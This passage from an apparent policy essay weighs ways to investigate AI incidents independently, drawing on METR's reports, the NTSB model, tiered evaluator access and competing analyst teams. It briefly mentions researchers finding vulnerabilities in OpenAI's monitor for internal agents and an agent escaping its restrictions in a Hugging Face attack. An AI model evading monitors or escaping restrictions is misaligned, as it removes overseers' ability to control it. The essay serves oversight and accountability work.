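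This would cover most of what Hill and Novak lack, but it is only a proposal, and companies can refuse. They also keep some control over the evidence. Participating companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the May report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's access was still much better than in its early pilots. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR told its supporters that deeper access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed.

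Invited researchers can also produce unwelcome findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. But the public can't tell what else they found.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate plane crashes and other transport accidents without an invitation, and it can subpoena records and witnesses. It is separate from the regulator, so it can criticise the regulator too. It can recommend changes but can't order them. Its job is to establish the probable cause of an accident, not to assign legal blame, and the law bars parties from using its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies less reason to hide what went wrong.

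The NTSB also solves part of the publication problem. It normally opens a public file, called a docket, with factual reports, interviews and technical data, so other experts can check its reasoning. It withholds some material, such as the recording of the pilots' conversation, though it may publish a transcript. An AI investigator could treat agents' transcripts similarly, publishing most of the text and describing anything it removed.

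The NTSB model has weaknesses. The NTSB relies on technical staff from manufacturers and airlines because they know the equipment, though it excludes their lawyers and writes the final analysis itself. An AI investigator would probably depend on developers even more. Its independence would also depend on the politicians who appoint its board and set its budget. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, whose term had not ended. An investigation also often takes a year or more, and by then an AI company may have replaced the system under investigation.

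Legislators would also have to say which incidents the investigator should examine. An agent that escapes its restrictions but does little damage is a less obvious case than a plane crash. Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, an investigator apparently could not have opened a case on the Hugging Face attack.

Structured access means giving evaluators controlled use of a model, usually before release, without handing over a copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but they get little other information about it. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about the model. The highest gives evaluators full access to those workings,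 comprehensive information about the model, and the ability to train it further.

Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and argue that better access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. A citizen could use the access levels herself when she reads that outside experts found no dangerous capability. That finding is much weaker evidence if the experts had the lowest level of access for four days than if they had the highest for a month.

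Giving evaluators more access creates more opportunities for leaks. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry one's secrets to another, and an attacker might target the evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest protections from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of every file opened. These measures address most of the security objection, but they don't give evaluators a right to publish.

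Unlike the other designs, competing analysts would show the public how much a result depends on who did the analysis. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, a disagreement that a reader who saw only one team's answer would have missed.

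A developer could do the same after a serious incident, choosing one team itself and letting its critics choose another. Each team would write its report before seeing the other's, which would give the independence that Goldman's calculation requires. METR's team used about $400,000 in computing credits, so three such teams might need $1.2 million, a modest sum for a large AI company.

Any fault in the data would still affect every competing team. If OpenAI had given three teams only the transcripts it first supplied for the Hugging Face investigation, all three would have missed most of the relevant activity, and their agreement might have looked like confirmation. Competing teams would therefore work better alongside an investigator like the NTSB that has the power to obtain complete records. The investigator would collect the evidence and open as much of it as possible to the teams, who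 could then check its reading. Until legislators create such a body, companies could at least let a second team read whatever they show the first.
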